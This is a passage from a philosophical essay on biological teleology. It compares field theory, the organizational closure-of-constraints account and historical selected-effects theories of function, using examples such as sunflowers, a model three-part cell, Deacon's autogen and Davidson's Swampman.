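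Part of this disagreement goes away if we specify the goal more carefully. Being directed towards *that* crystal is relational, because the bacterium cannot have this goal in a drop that contains no crystal. Its general tendency to approach sugar belongs to the bacterium, which can carry it from one drop to another. Field theory explains the particular destination much better than the general tendency. Nagel's account mainly explains the tendency, although its range of conditions already includes the surroundings in which a system can compensate for disturbances. Neither description includes how the bacterium came to exist.

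Field theorists give natural selection an unusual role. Babcock and McShea treat a species' ecology as an enormous field that guides a lineage over many generations. A lineage is much larger than any single bacterium and lasts far longer. It could evolve towards better receptors under this influence, but the bacterium in the drop still responds to the sugar around it now.

### A sunflower at night

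Babcock and McShea often use the example of a young sunflower, whose head follows the sun from east to west. The head turns because one side of the stem grows faster than the other. They accept that this growth depends on genes and other mechanisms inside the plant, but say the direction comes from the sun. If a passing animal bends the stem, for instance, sunlight brings the plant back into line. According to the conference abstract *Field goals*, the head would stop moving without the sun's rays because there would be no direction.

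A sunflower's head keeps moving after sunset. During the night it turns back so that it faces east before the sun rises. In 2016, the plant biologist Hagop Atamian and his colleagues reported that this movement depends on the plant's circadian clock, an internal rhythm with a period of about a day. When they moved sunflowers from a field to a room with a fixed light overhead, the plants kept bending back and forth for several days.

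Babcock and McShea cite the same study as evidence that sunflowers have such a rhythm. They also cite 1979 experiments in which sunflowers stopped moving from east to west in a greenhouse with a fixed light. Both results can be right if the movement fades over several days. In either case, the head does not stop as soon as it has no moving sun to follow, so the plant must contain something that determines which way it turns at night.

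Field theorists could reply that a field inside the plant guides the stem in the dark. McShea and Babcock say that the fields governing circadian rhythms lie mostly inside the organism, and that a field only has to be outside the parts it guides. If a sunflower has such a field, the theory still holds. But the direction then comes from within the plant, and a system-property theorist who says that the plant's present organization makes it turn east has no reason to object. Field theorists would also need to identify this field, as Levin's work does for flatworms. A clock inside each cell would not be enough, because it is not larger than the cell.

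They could reply instead that the movement at night isn't goal-directed. McShea and Babcock compare an old mechanical watch with a modern one that corrects itself using signals from a phone. If the old watch runs slow, it stays slow until somebody resets it, so they deny that it is goal-directed. A sunflower in the dark may be like the old watch, repeating a daily routine without correcting errors.

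A gardener could test this by turning the pot 180 degrees at dusk. If only the clock guides the plant, its head will turn overnight towards the side of the pot that used to face east and now faces west. It will face away from the sunrise, and nothing will correct the mistake until morning. If the plant does this, its turn at night shows little persistence, and Babcock and McShea are right that it needs outside signals to recover from such a disturbance. They argue similarly that a beetle relying on a fixed internal route would go far off course after a single knock.

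This supports a more modest theory than the one Babcock and McShea defend. A system needs information from its surroundings to correct errors in its position, and light provides that information to a sunflower. But light can correct the plant only because the stem responds by growing in a way that turns the head towards it. The same light would not turn a wooden post. Babcock and McShea agree that such mechanisms are indispensable, yet they reserve the word "direct" for the field. Their own example gives little reason to do so, since sunlight and the growth response together keep the head facing the sun by day, and the plant's clock turns it east in the dark.

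A sunflower's turn at night does depend on the light of earlier days, which set its clock. But that setting is now a state of the plant's cells. A sunflower with its cells in the same state would turn east tonight even if it had never been in the sun.

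## Candle flames, living cells and systems that keep themselves going

A bacterium that reaches sugar can use it to rebuild the receptors and motors that took it there. A thermostat keeps a room warm, but the warmth does not repair its sensor or replace its wiring. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference explains why organisms have goals of their own.

A candle flame helps to keep itself going. *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) quotes the theorist Mark Bickhard's description of this process. The flame's heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning and vaporises more wax for fuel. It also makes the surrounding air rise, which carries away exhaust gases and draws in oxygen. But the flame doesn't make the wax or the wick, whereas a cell makes much more of what it depends on. The cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and some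 of those enzymes make the membrane's molecules. Both wear out, so the cell has to keep replacing them.

### Closure of constraints

In this literature, a constraint is something that steers a process and is still there afterwards. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and can then act again, whereas the reaction uses up its starting materials. Whether something counts as a constraint depends on the timescale. An enzyme that lasts for hours is effectively permanent during a reaction that takes a fraction of a second, but over a day it is a product that the cell has to replace.

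As Cuciniello (2026) explains in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, a set of constraints has closure when each one depends on another member of the set, and some other member depends on it. Imagine a very simple cell with three parts:

- Pores let in building blocks, which join up into new copies of an enzyme.
- The enzyme takes a nutrient that seeps in without help and turns it into fat molecules, which replenish the membrane.
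- The membrane is the only place where new pores can form.

The enzyme therefore depends on the pores, the membrane on the enzyme, and the pores on the membrane. Let *P*, *E* and *M* be the amounts of pores, enzyme and membrane. Suppose that each part decays at a rate of 10 per cent an hour, and that the cell makes it in proportion to the part it depends on. Then, per hour,

*E* changes at a rate of 0.1 × (*P* − *E*), *M* at 0.1 × (*E* − *M*), and *P* at 0.1 × (*M* − *P*).

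If there are 100 units of each part, production exactly makes up for decay. Suppose a poison plugs every pore, including any new ones, so no more building blocks come in. After 10 hours, 37 units of enzyme and 74 units of membrane are left. After 50 hours, there is less than 1 unit of enzyme and about 4 of membrane. The poison acts only on the pores, but the whole cell disappears because no part can last without the others.

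A cell with closure still needs a steady supply of matter and energy from outside, but it produces the structures that direct this supply. *A Matter of Time* notes that a virus cannot regenerate all of its constraints outside a host, so by this standard it is not autonomous.

Mossio and Bich distinguish closure from a mere cycle, such as the water cycle, in which clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, and water from lakes and seas forms clouds again. Each stage turns into the next, but the slope of the ground, which the cycle did not make, determines where the rivers run. Rivers do cut their own beds, but water would still circulate if they didn't. In the imaginary cell, a pore controls the supply of material from which an enzyme forms, but does not itself turn into the enzyme. The pore would not exist without a membrane that the enzyme helps to make. The philosopher Georg Toepfer counts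 cycles like that of water as teleological systems. Mossio and Bich reject this because it would leave nothing distinctive about organisms.

### Self-maintenance as a goal

On the organizational account, a system has a goal of its own when its activity helps to maintain the conditions its existence depends on, and those conditions are the goal. The idea goes back to Kant's description of organisms. Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno applied it to functions in 2009. On their view, the function of a part is what it contributes to an organization that in turn maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. Pumping blood therefore helps to explain why the heart is still there, as Wright's formula requires, without reference to the hearts of ancestors.

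García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, warns that a thing can be necessary for an effect without being there for the sake of that effect. Hearts, for example, are necessary for heart attacks. The organizational account can deny that hearts exist for the sake of heart attacks, because heart attacks don't help to maintain the body that maintains the heart.

The account also distinguishes organisms from artefacts. Mossio and Bich write that a knife's goal is not to maintain itself, whereas an organism's goal and its existence are the same. They object that definitions based on feedback do not capture this difference, because they apply equally to a temperature that somebody chose for a room and a temperature that an animal needs to live.

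Mossio and Bich also think that organization is a more basic source of goals than natural selection, because selection can act only on organisms that already survive and reproduce. This is a good reason to think that selection presupposes self-maintenance, but it doesn't show that self-maintenance involves a goal, which a historical theorist would deny. In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as self-producing, much as the organizational account does, but concluded that they had no purposes at all. Varela later changed his mind, but his earlier position shows that someone can accept the biology and still ask why self-maintenance should amount to a goal.

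### A flame and a stick

According to Mossio and Bich, researchers disagree about whether a flame maintains itself. Some think the pattern of burning helps to produce the conditions it needs. Others think outside conditions are enough to determine what the flame does, and that observers read self-maintenance into it. Mossio and Bich accept that if flames do constrain themselves, the organizational account implies that they have a goal. The goal would be very simple, since a flame has only one constraint, the overall pattern, and its parts have no functions.

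Suppose a stick floating down a stream lodges against a rock, and the water it deflects swirls back and pins it there. The stick stays because it creates the backwash, and the backwash exists because the stick is there. This fits Wright's formula, but hardly anyone would say that the stick's purpose is to create backwash, or that it is trying to stay where it is.

If a goal requires closure, the organizational account correctly implies that the stick has no goal. The backwash holds the stick in place but doesn't produce or repair the wood, and the rock and the current would be there anyway. Without the backwash, the stick would float away intact.

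The case is harder for anyone who thinks flames have goals. The arrangement of stick, rock and swirling water, unlike the stick itself, lasts only while it deflects the current in the right way. Like the flame, it has one constraint that helps to preserve itself. A defender could reply that a flame forms from a huge number of molecules, whereas the stick arrived ready-made, but it isn't clear why this difference should affect which of them has a goal. The account is easier to defend if it requires closure and doesn't attribute goals to flames.

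The American anthropologist Terrence Deacon excludes flames for another reason. In his theory, which García-Valdecasas defends, flames and whirlpools tend to use up the differences in energy and material that drive them as fast as possible. A flame that burns more strongly finishes the candle sooner. Deacon thinks a goal can arise only when such processes restrain one another.

His model is an imaginary structure called an autogen, which resembles a virus without genes. It works as follows:

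1. Several kinds of molecule speed up one another's production.
2. These reactions also produce molecules that join up into a shell.
3. The shell tends to form where the reactions are fastest, so it tends to enclose the molecules that drive them. The reactions may then stop.
4. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are available, the reactions start again and build a new shell, or more than one.

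A closed autogen may do nothing for years, but it still has the tendency to rebuild itself if broken. It seems to be directed at being whole, because its present structure would make it recover from damage.

Besides this tendency, García-Valdecasas requires someone or something that benefits. Suppose molecule A helps to make B, B helps to make C, and C helps to make A. The loop produces more molecules of each kind, but each new A is a different molecule from the original, and a kind of molecule cannot benefit. He concludes that the loop has no goal, and objects that the organizational account never establishes who benefits from closure. He thinks the beneficiary in an autogen is the whole that the processes preserve.

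The autogen does not seem to have a stronger claim to a beneficiary than the imaginary cell with three parts. A rebuilt autogen may contain different molecules from the old one, so the same beneficiary can persist only as a set of relations between molecules. The cell also preserves such a set of relations, so if that is enough for a beneficiary, the cell has one too.

### How much past closure requires

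In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe the organizational approach as a synchronic alternative to accounts based on selection. The approach doesn't require evolution, but its claim that a system's activity explains why the system *still* exists seems to refer to the past. For example, the membrane exists now because the enzyme was making fat molecules some hours ago.

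Mossio and Bich follow the biologist Robert Rosen in describing closure without any order in time. Cuciniello explains that this means taking a period long enough for every constraint to have its effect, treating it as a single block, and recording only which constraints depend on which. *A Matter of Time* accepts that such a diagram can be timeless, but stresses that no cell is. Each constraint works only for a limited period, and other processes have to regenerate it before it fails, so closure takes time.

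This doesn't settle whether closure is a synchronic property, because a synchronic property may also take time to detect. Suppose a chemist assembles the imaginary cell at noon from bottled parts, with 100 units of each. A minute later, almost everything in the cell still comes from the bottles. By noon the next day, the cell has made about nine-tenths of its material itself. If having a goal requires only that the parts are arranged so that they will produce one another, the cell has its goal from the start. If the parts must already have produced one another, the cell acquires its goal gradually over the first day or so.

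The second reading makes the goal synchronic, and it seems more plausible because the cell works the same way at one minute past twelve as it does a day later. But it weakens one of the account's main attractions. At noon, the membrane exists because the chemist put it there, so the cell's activity doesn't yet explain why its parts exist, only why they will last. The first reading makes goals historical, though the history covers only a matter of hours in the life of a single cell and involves no ancestors or selection.

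*A Matter of Time* also allows that a synthetic, nonliving system could be an agent, but regenerating its own constraints would not be enough. The system would also have to use its present state to prepare for what may happen later, and change how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly.

### Salmon and crossword puzzles

Most Pacific salmon swim up a river, spawn and die soon after. Spawning does nothing to keep the fish alive, so its goal can't be the fish's survival. A similar problem led the philosopher Craig DeLancey to propose separate accounts of functions that serve an organism and functions that serve the next generation. As Cuciniello reports, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno replied that a single account covers both, because an organization can maintain itself across generations. The salmon's eggs help maintain an organization that includes parents and offspring.

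This reply needs reproduction but not natural selection, so it would work even if all salmon were identical. However, it changes whose goal we are talking about, because a particular fish struggles up the river, but the system that maintains itself is a succession of fish. An observer can find out what this fish is after by watching what it does when its way is blocked. If it tries another channel and leaps over a weir, its behaviour is directed upstream, whether or not that helps it survive or benefits its descendants.

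Nahas thinks the organizational account concentrates on how purposes are physically possible, and as a result has a narrow idea of what they are. In his view, an agent pursues a way of life, which consists of many goal-directed activities that fit together over its life cycle. Spawning is clearly part of a salmon's way of life. But this view relies on a notion of goal-directed activity from the start, and Nahas acknowledges that the ecological approach he builds on may leave it unclear when that approach applies.

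People do many things that help neither their own survival nor anyone's reproduction, such as solving crossword puzzles. Barandiaran and Rama extend the organizational account to such behaviour through habits. Acting on a habit strengthens the connections in the nervous system that support it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but think that a network of habits can form a system with its own conditions for survival. For example, a habit of doing the crossword at breakfast may depend on habits of reading and getting up early, and help to preserve them.

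According to Barandiaran and Rama, goal-directed behaviour must meet three requirements:

- It begins in relation to a goal.
- It compensates for disturbances or switches to another strategy.
- It ends appropriately, for instance because the agent recognizes success or has reason to give up.

Someone doing a crossword meets all of these. She fetches a pencil, moves to another clue when she is stuck, and stops when the grid is full.

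These requirements describe her goal well, but the self-maintenance of her habits seems to add little. Suppose a man tries one crossword on a train, finishes it and never does another. He was trying to fill in the grid even if doing so strengthened no lasting habit. He relied on older habits of reading and writing, but they would have helped him write a letter just as well. His goal is easier to identify from how he responded to the clues.

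### From "would cease to exist" to "ought"

Mossio and Bich claim that closure provides norms as well as goals. An organism must behave in certain ways to keep existing, and they take this as a standard by which its behaviour can be right or wrong. Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, considers various interpretations of this argument and concludes that it doesn't straightforwardly link organization to norms.

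The flame will go out if it stops drawing in oxygen, but it doesn't follow that it ought to draw in oxygen, or that a flame that goes out has made a mistake. Likewise, the imaginary cell will disappear if its pores stop working. To conclude that the pores *ought* to work, we need to assume that the cell ought to continue, and we can't infer that from closure alone. Corti suggests that it might be better to stipulate the norm. Biologists could agree to call a process correct when it helps to keep an organism going. They could apply this standard consistently, but it would be a standard only because they had adopted it.

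Barandiaran and Rama explain error differently, using a well-known mistake in infants. After finding a toy several times under one cover, an infant may reach for the same cover again even though she has just watched someone hide the toy under another. This mistake doesn't threaten her life. They explain it as a failure of coordination among her goals and ways of acting, since her old way of reaching no longer serves her goal of getting the toy. This account is plausible, and it refers to how her behaviour is organized now. But it relies on a goal she already has, so it can't also explain why organisms have goals at all.

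Corti's objection mainly threatens the claim that an organism's goals, unlike a thermostat's, come with a built-in standard of success. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that self-maintaining systems are goal-directed in the basic sense, because a system can tend to keep a certain state by adjusting to circumstances whether or not it ought to.

### What regulation aims at

Closure doesn't guarantee even a basic tendency to return to a particular state. Suppose something destroys half the pores in the imaginary cell, leaving 50 units of pores and 100 of each other part. With the rates given earlier, all three parts settle at about 83 units. The cell can replace its losses at that level as well as it did at 100, and it could do the same at 40, so it keeps itself going without recovering. To return to 100, it would need something more, such as a mechanism that speeds up production whenever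 a part falls below that level.

Real organisms have such mechanisms. If a person loses a kidney, the other one grows and takes on more of the work. Defenders of the organizational account call this regulation, and some also use it to explain how organisms change. Cuciniello argues that the account works for a stable organization but has trouble explaining change. When a tadpole turns into a frog, it loses its gills and tail. If the tadpole's goal were to maintain its present organization, it is hard to see why it would dismantle these parts.

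Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings have replied that a tadpole does not have becoming a frog as a future goal. In their view, each stage maintains itself, and regulation controls the change from one to the next. Cuciniello objects that regulatory mechanisms work partly independently of the processes they control, so what they do is "underdetermined by present circular relations". This leaves it unclear where the mechanisms' goals come from. Some defenders say that the mechanisms evolved, but this seems to bring back natural selection, which the account was supposed to do without. Cuciniello tentatively suggests treating the organism as part of a larger organized system, perhaps its lineage, whose evolution organisms help to shape.

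Tadpole development supports this objection. A tadpole whose thyroid gland has been removed usually keeps growing but never becomes a frog. It still keeps itself alive, so the need to stay alive doesn't explain why normal tadpoles become frogs.

Yet an organism's present organization includes its regulatory mechanisms as well as the circular relations among its parts. In the imaginary cell, a mechanism that speeds up production below 100 units has that threshold now, just as a thermostat has its setting. A normal tadpole has a gland that releases thyroid hormone, and tissues that respond to the hormone in particular ways. Natural selection presumably explains why tadpoles have these mechanisms, but a biologist can discover what the mechanisms do, and which disturbances they can overcome, by experimenting on living tadpoles. Cuciniello's argument is therefore a strong objection to deriving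 all of an organism's goals from its need to keep itself in existence, but a much weaker objection to deriving them from its present organization.

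## Whether an accidental copy of an organism would have goals

To find out whether an animal's goals depend on its ancestry, we would need an animal, such as a tadpole, that had all the usual mechanisms but no evolutionary past. Nobody has ever experimented on one, so philosophers have had to imagine such animals.

The most famous accidental copy is Swampman, whom the American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the two apart, but Davidson thought they differed. Swampman can't recognize Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and Davidson did not see how Swampman could mean anything by his words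 or have any thoughts.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan had described a similar double in 1984. She explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Davidson was interested in Swampman's lack of a personal past, and she in his lack of ancestors. She concluded that an accidental double would have no intentions or hopes, which bears more directly on goals.

Other philosophers used such cases against the historical account. Boorse, in *Wright on functions* (1976), imagined a species that comes into being by accident. Its organs would seem to have the usual functions, although no earlier member had used them. Bigelow and Pargetter, in *Functions* (1987), imagined a world exactly like ours except that it came into existence by chance five minutes ago. Nothing in that world has had time to evolve, so on the historical account, hearts there do not have the function of pumping blood.

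A milder version of the problem arises with real organisms. Changing a single amino acid in one protein can make *E. coli* resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin, so the first bacterium with this mutation may survive a dose that kills its neighbours. The blog article *Rethinking Biological Functions* points out that, on the selected-effects account, such a trait has no function until selection has favoured it over generations, even though it is useful straight away.

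The argument from an accidental copy to the conclusion that goals don't need a history goes as follows:

1. The copy's parts work as the original's did, so in the same surroundings it would respond to any change in the same way.
2. The copy has no history of selection.
3. The copy has goals.
4. Therefore, a thing can have goals without a history of selection.

Few people would dispute the first two steps, so the argument depends on the third. Suppose Swampman climbs out of the swamp on a cold evening and shivers until he is warm. He sets off for Davidson's house, walks round a fallen tree, and tries the back door when he finds the front door locked. Nagel would say that he has goals. A historical theorist can agree that Swampman does all this and still deny that he has goals, just as they can for the thermostat that came together by accident. To settle the matter, we need to know what a history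 of selection is supposed to add, because both sides can already agree that Swampman behaves exactly like Davidson.

### What selection explains about a heart

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a rough two-part definition of function. A thing has the function of producing an effect if it is a copy of earlier things that had that effect, and exists partly because they had it. A thing can also have a function if something else produced it as a way of performing its own function. For example, a flatfish may take on a pattern that no flatfish has had before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the fish, because the fish's skin has the function of matching the seabed.

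One argument for this approach is that selection explains why hearts exist. According to Garson, biologists who attribute a function to a trait often want to explain why the trait is there. For example, the leading theory is that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. This seems backwards, since a zebra must have stripes before they can deter anything, but it makes sense if the explanation refers to earlier zebras, whose stripes helped them leave more offspring. Likewise, the pumping that a woman's heart will do this afternoon can't explain why she has a heart, but the pumping of her ancestors' hearts can, because without it they wouldn't have lived long enough to have children.

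Philosophers disagree about how much selection explains. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, accepts Elliott Sober's argument that selection explains the statistics of populations, such as why strong hearts are common, but not the properties of any particular individual. Capraru therefore explains a particular heart by the events in its line of descent, in which each ancestor's heart helped it to survive. This explanation is still historical, but it does not require hearts to have competed with anything. *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) takes the statistical view of selection further and looks for the source of purposes in what individual organisms do to adapt.

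Selection also separates functions from side effects. A beating heart makes a sound, but the sound is not what hearts are for. Imagine 200 young animals, half with strong hearts and half with weak ones, and suppose that half of each group have loud hearts. If 80 per cent of those with strong hearts and 40 per cent of those with weak hearts survive to breed, 80 strong hearts and 40 weak ones remain, and half of the survivors still have loud hearts. Selection has favoured pumping but not noise. In real animals a strong heartbeat may also be loud, so noise could spread too, but it would spread because of the pumping.

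The historical account also explains malfunction. A badly diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, and that is why we call it diseased. Millikan argues that such a heart belongs in the same category as healthy ones because it descends from hearts that pumped. Resemblance isn't enough, since a piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar. We can't go by what most members of a category achieve either, because most mating displays may fail to attract a mate.

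Finally, a heart does many things besides pump, such as taking up space in the chest and warming the tissue around it. Selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for taking up space, so a history of selection rules out some effects as the heart's purpose, but it doesn't leave only one. Pumping moves the blood, the blood delivers oxygen, and the oxygen keeps the animal alive, and selection favoured hearts for all of these. Karen Neander, another leading defender of the historical account, suggested in 1995 that a part's function is the effect it contributes most directly. That seems right for the heart, which isn't malfunctioning when diseased lungs leave the blood short of oxygen. But then we are choosing pumping because of how the heart and lungs divide the work, and they divide it the same way in Swampman.

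### From hearts to mice

These arguments are about organs, but goals belong to whole systems. Millikan extends her account to behaviour by pointing out that we classify much of it by its purpose. For example, a cat that stalks a bird is still stalking even if it fails to catch the bird. She thinks that defining purposive behaviour by its usual success wrongly makes failure a borderline case.

She also argues that present tendencies are not enough to identify a goal. A mouse tends to run away from cats, but not if it is under water, at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit or full of cyanide. People who define goals by tendencies usually exclude these cases by adding "under normal conditions". But being under water is normal for a shark, so we need to know what makes conditions normal for a mouse. They can't just be the average conditions for mice. If somebody threw every mouse except one, Amos, into outer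 space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and Amos's main tendency under "normal conditions" would be to explode. Millikan thinks "normal conditions" has to mean something like the conditions earlier mice were in when these tendencies helped them survive.

This is a good argument about what makes a mouse work properly, but it is less convincing about goals. As with the cat at the mousehole, an experimenter can list the conditions in which Amos heads for safety without calling any of them normal, and the list is true of Amos wherever the other mice are. Millikan would object that any threshold for how strong or general a tendency must be to count as purposive is arbitrary. But this is only a problem for people who think there is a sharp line, and McShea, for one, thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees.

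### Fool's gold and Swampcow

Millikan admits that her definition conflicts with what many people would say about an accidental double. She replies that they would be wrong, as people are when they take fool's gold for gold. Nothing as complex as a human body has ever existed without a history of selection, so complex goal-directed behaviour is an excellent sign of purpose. But the behaviour is not what gives something a purpose, just as turning litmus paper red is not what makes a liquid an acid.

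Millikan calls her definition of function theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O. People could recognize water before they knew any chemistry, and William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood round the body, long before the theory of natural selection. Boorse, Nagel and others had objected that Harvey couldn't have meant anything about selection when he spoke of the heart's function. If Millikan is right, he didn't need to, because he was talking about something whose nature biologists discovered later.

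Neander (1991) defends the same account of functions in *Functions as Selected Effects*, but thinks Millikan was wrong to defend it by rejecting conceptual analysis. Neander analyses what biologists now mean by "function", which may differ from what Harvey meant or what other people mean. If it does, a biologist's verdict on whether Swampman's heart has a function is evidence about one scientific use of the word. Biologists, let alone engineers, may not use "goal" in the same way.

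One weakness of the comparison with fool's gold is that a jeweller can distinguish fool's gold from real gold by testing it, because it is brittle and much lighter. The number of protons in a gold atom is a present fact about the atom and helps to explain how gold behaves. Swampman has the same nerves and sweat glands as Davidson, so no test of his body could reveal a hidden difference of this kind. A forged banknote would be a better comparison, but to use it we would already have to agree that goals depend on origin.

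The British philosopher David Papineau also compares the theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. On his view, it says what purposes and thoughts turn out to be in the actual world, so an imaginary Swampman is no more a counterexample than an imaginary liquid that merely looks like water. This defence is reasonable as long as Swampman is imaginary. But if physicists discovered that our own world is five minutes old, hardly anyone would conclude that nobody has ever tried to catch a bus. We would probably decide that the theory was wrong, much as people would go on calling the liquid in their taps "water" if chemists found that it wasn't H₂O. Selection therefore seems to be a hypothesis about where purposes come from, and is less clearly part of what they are.

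Mutations make it harder to dismiss the problem as imaginary. Suppose a mutation changes one of *E. coli*'s receptors so that the bacterium swims towards a chemical that no earlier bacterium responded to. It climbs the gradient and corrects its course when a current diverts it. A historical theorist could use the second part of Millikan's definition to say that the receptor system has the function of guiding bacteria towards whatever it detects, so this new movement has a derived purpose. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* defends derived functions against the objection that selection cannot account for new traits. Derived functions may well work here, but selection then explains only why the bacterium has a guidance system. A biologist has to look at its current receptor to find out what it is swimming towards.

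Another reply concerns biological kinds. Neander imagines Swampcow, an accidental double of a cow. Biologists generally define a species by descent, so Swampcow isn't a cow, and she thinks it is not up to philosophers to correct them. Millikan develops the point with what she calls real kinds. The members of a real kind resemble one another for a good reason, so studying one teaches us about the rest. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs share a gene pool and have faced similar selection pressures. Swampman resembles Davidson in great detail, but nothing connects him with the rest of humanity. According to Millikan, he is neither tall nor short, because he has no group to compare him with, and thinking is not the function of his brain.

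This shows that Swampman isn't biologically human, but not that he has no goals, because a thing can belong to more than one real kind, as Millikan herself says. If Yi and colleagues are right, every system that adapts robustly and perfectly contains integral feedback. That generalization holds for a good reason, and it would include an accidental bacterium as well as an evolved one. Systems that correct their errors may therefore form a real kind, whose members are grouped by how they work rather than by ancestry.

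Millikan also wonders, partly as a joke, whether Swampman is possible at all. Large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when their ingredients happen to collide, because cells have to build them step by step. Physics might allow Davidson's decomposition to run in reverse, but the resulting Swampman's bodily processes would also run backwards, with light streaming out of his eyes and hamburgers coming out of his mouth. If no accident could produce a working Swampman, we may have little reason to trust our intuitions about him. But this objection is weaker for simpler cases, since a thermostat could form by accident more easily than a person could, and mutant bacteria do exist.

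Another difficulty for the historical account is how much history a function requires. Suppose Swampman has a daughter. Her heart is a copy of his, and it exists partly because his heart kept him alive long enough to become a father. By the first part of Millikan's rough definition, her heart seems to have the function of pumping, although his never had that function. If one generation can make the difference, the historical account has trouble explaining why so small a change should separate a creature with no purposes from one with a full set. Very old history is also not always enough. Capraru notes that ostriches have wings partly because their remote ancestors flew, but that their wings are no longer for flying.

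### Functions without a history

The case for the historical account is weaker because another account can also explain functions. Bigelow and Pargetter propose that a trait has a function if it gives an organism a propensity that makes it more likely to survive in its natural habitat. On their account, a bee's sting has a function even if the bee never uses it. Swampman's heart also has a function from the start, as does the mutation that protects a bacterium from streptomycin.

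Defenders of the propensity theory argue that it explains something the historical account cannot. If having a function just means having helped earlier organisms to survive, we can't say that hearts survived *because* they had a function. On the propensity theory we can, because hearts already had the function when they began to help. Mitchell, in *Function, Fitness and Disposition*, objects that propensities don't answer the question historical theories were meant to answer. The two sides seem to want different explanations. A propensity can explain why a new kind of heart will probably spread, while past selection explains why present-day hearts exist.

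Heart sounds are a problem for the propensity theory. Doctors use them to detect disease, so a heart that makes them gives its owner a slightly better chance of survival. The theory then seems to imply that one function of the heartbeat is to alert doctors. Bigelow and Pargetter reply that the sound is an unavoidable result of pumping and would be there whether or not it helped anyone. Their reply gives the right answer, but it relies on asking whether the benefit helps the trait persist. That is close to the historical theorist's question, although it can be asked about the future as well as the past.

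"Natural habitat" is also hard to define for something without a past. Bigelow and Pargetter say that when an environment changes suddenly, the term at first still refers to the old one, but Swampman has no old environment. We could count the surroundings he finds himself in as his habitat, but then his lungs would have no function if he had formed at the bottom of a lake.

Malfunction is a more serious problem. A heart that can't pump gives its owner no propensity to survive, so it seems to have no function that it could fail to perform. Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, avoids this by considering what would happen if the heart did pump. Roughly, an organ has the function of doing something if doing it would improve the organism's inclusive fitness, meaning its success in passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives. More exactly, there must be a non-actual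 situation, fairly close to ours, in which the organ does this and it improves fitness, and that situation must be closer than any non-actual one in which the organ does this and it doesn't improve fitness. If Swampman's heart stops, it still has the function of pumping, because pumping would keep him alive.

The words "fairly close" exclude absurd cases. Wiggling one's ears would be very useful if it killed approaching predators, but that situation is too remote from ours to give ears such a function. Nanay holds that what counts as close depends on the context of the explanation, which is a real weakness. A heart that has briefly stopped is close to one that pumps, but a heart that is mostly scar tissue is much further away, and a surgeon and a pathologist might differ on whether it counts as close. The scarred heart would then have a function in one conversation and none in another, whereas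 on the historical account it has the same function in both.

Nanay also objects that the historical account is circular. On that account, the function of Davidson's heart depends on what earlier hearts did, so we need to know which earlier organs were hearts. If hearts are defined as the organs that have the function of pumping, the account relies on the notion of function it is meant to explain. Capraru answers that an animal's organ corresponds to its parent's organ because the two develop in the same way, whatever they are for. We can then trace the series back without mentioning functions. This seems to remove the circularity, so Nanay's objection is not a strong reason to reject the historical account.

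Nagel and Boorse took the remaining approach, on which a part's function is what it contributes to a system's goals. On this view, Swampman's sweat glands are for cooling because they help him stay near 37 °C. One difficulty is that contributions can be accidental. Bertrand Russell's smoking once saved his life, because he sat in the smoking section of a plane and the passengers in the other section died. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, require a contribution to be regular, which excludes Russell's smoking. They suggest that a contribution may be regular enough if natural selection could act on it, even if it never has.

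They explain malfunction by looking only at the occasions when a trait helps. Suppose an epidemic leaves only 1 per cent of hearts able to pump enough blood to keep their owners alive. Those hearts all still do it by pumping, so pumping is still what hearts are for. The same reasoning applies to sperm, most of which never fertilize an egg.

The philosopher Fabian Hundertmark raised a dilemma in reply to Dong and Piccinini. If a trait can have a function that none of its kind performs, then wombs might have the function of releasing eggs, since that would also be useful. If at least some of its kind must perform the function, then the trait loses it when an epidemic stops the trait from working in everyone. The problem is worse for Swampman. If he forms with a heart that has already stopped, there is no other heart of his kind to compare it with. We could compare it with working human hearts,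 which have nearly the same structure. That comparison depends only on present facts, but Millikan would ask why human hearts are the relevant ones, since driftwood can resemble an oar without being one. None of the non-historical theories explains malfunction as simply as the selected-effects account does.

### Historical functions and present goals

One can accept this advantage and still hold that Swampman has goals by treating functions and goals differently. Selection would determine what hearts and sweat glands are for, and an animal's present organization would determine which states it pursues. Swampman would then have the goal of keeping warm, although none of his organs would have a function. The examples of the plankton and the starving bacterium already gave some reason to separate functions from goals.

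That sounds odd, because his heart plainly helps him keep warm. Tugby holds that if a system is goal-directed, it is appropriate to ascribe functions to its parts. The compromise requires us either to reject this or to use "function" in two senses. Millikan already distinguishes functioning *as* something from having a purpose. Clouds function *as* rain-makers in the water cycle, but making rain is not their purpose. Swampman's heart could function as a pump in the same sense. Dong and Piccinini would also accept two notions, keeping "function" for regular contributions to goals and using "adaptation" for effects that selection has favoured.

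Capraru's own theory comes very close to the compromise. He thinks a heart has the function of pumping because the pumping of earlier hearts helped animals reach certain states, and so led to this animal's birth. Nagel would call these states the animals' goals, but Capraru calls them "homestates" and denies that they are purposes in themselves. Capraru would therefore agree that Swampman tends to return to 37 °C and that his sweat glands have no function, but he would not call the temperature a goal in any sense that implies purpose.

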